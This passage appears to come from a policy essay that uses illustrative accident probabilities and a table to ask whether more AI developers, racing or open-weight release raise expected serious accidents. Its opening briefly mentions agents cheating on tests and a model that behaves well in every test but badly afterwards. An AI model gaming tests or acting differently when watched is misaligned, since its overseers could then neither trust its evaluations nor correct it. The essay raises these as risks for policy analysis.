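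Learning from small failures may not protect developers from a large one. Practice at stopping agents from cheating on tests does little to prepare developers for a more capable model that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. Fixing a long list of minor faults also gives developers a reason to feel safe, and Sagan distrusted that kind of confidence.

### How more developers could change the number of accidents

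If, to use invented figures, four leading developers each had a 2 per cent chance of a serious accident per year, together they would have an expected 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 accidents a year, or one every twelve and a half years. If ten later entrants then built simpler systems, each with a 0.5 per cent chance, they would add 10 × 0.005 = 0.05 accidents a year. The total would rise to 0.13, or one accident every seven or eight years.

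Each entrant in this example is four times as safe as a leader, but the expected number of accidents still rises by more than 60 per cent. Waltz's claim that newcomers do no worse than those that came before them could therefore be true of AI, and its spread could still lead to more accidents.

The result changes if the newcomers affect how anyone behaves.

| Assumption | Each leader's yearly risk | Each entrant's yearly risk | Expected accidents a year |
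|---|---|---|---|
| Four leaders, no entrants | 2% | – | 0.08 |
| Ten entrants, leaders unaffected | 2% | 0.5% | 0.13 |
| Entrants learn from leaders' accidents | 2% | 0.1% | 0.09 |
| Entrants intensify a race | 3% | 1% | 0.22 |

If the entrants learn enough from the leaders to cut their own risk to 0.1 per cent, they add very little to the total risk. If their arrival makes everyone hurry, the total nearly triples, and more than half of the accidents happen at the leaders. Suspicion would naturally fall on the leaders, even though the entrants helped cause the rush. The entrants could also make the world safer, for example by finding faults that the leaders share, but to offset their own accidents they would have to cut each leader's risk from 2 to 0.75 per cent.

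These totals count every accident as equally bad. If an entrant's weaker system does a tenth as much damage when it fails, ten entrants at 0.5 per cent each add as much expected harm as 0.005 accidents at a leader, an increase of about 6 per cent. But if one entrant publishes its weights and a thousand organizations run the model, each with a 0.01 per cent annual chance of a serious accident, they would add 0.1 expected accidents a year, more than the four leaders together. No government could reduce that number by persuading the entrant to be more careful afterwards.

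The figures are also relevant to what governments should do first. Keeping out all ten entrants would prevent 0.05 accidents a year. Cutting each leader's risk from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent would prevent 0.06 and would not require stopping the technology from spreading.
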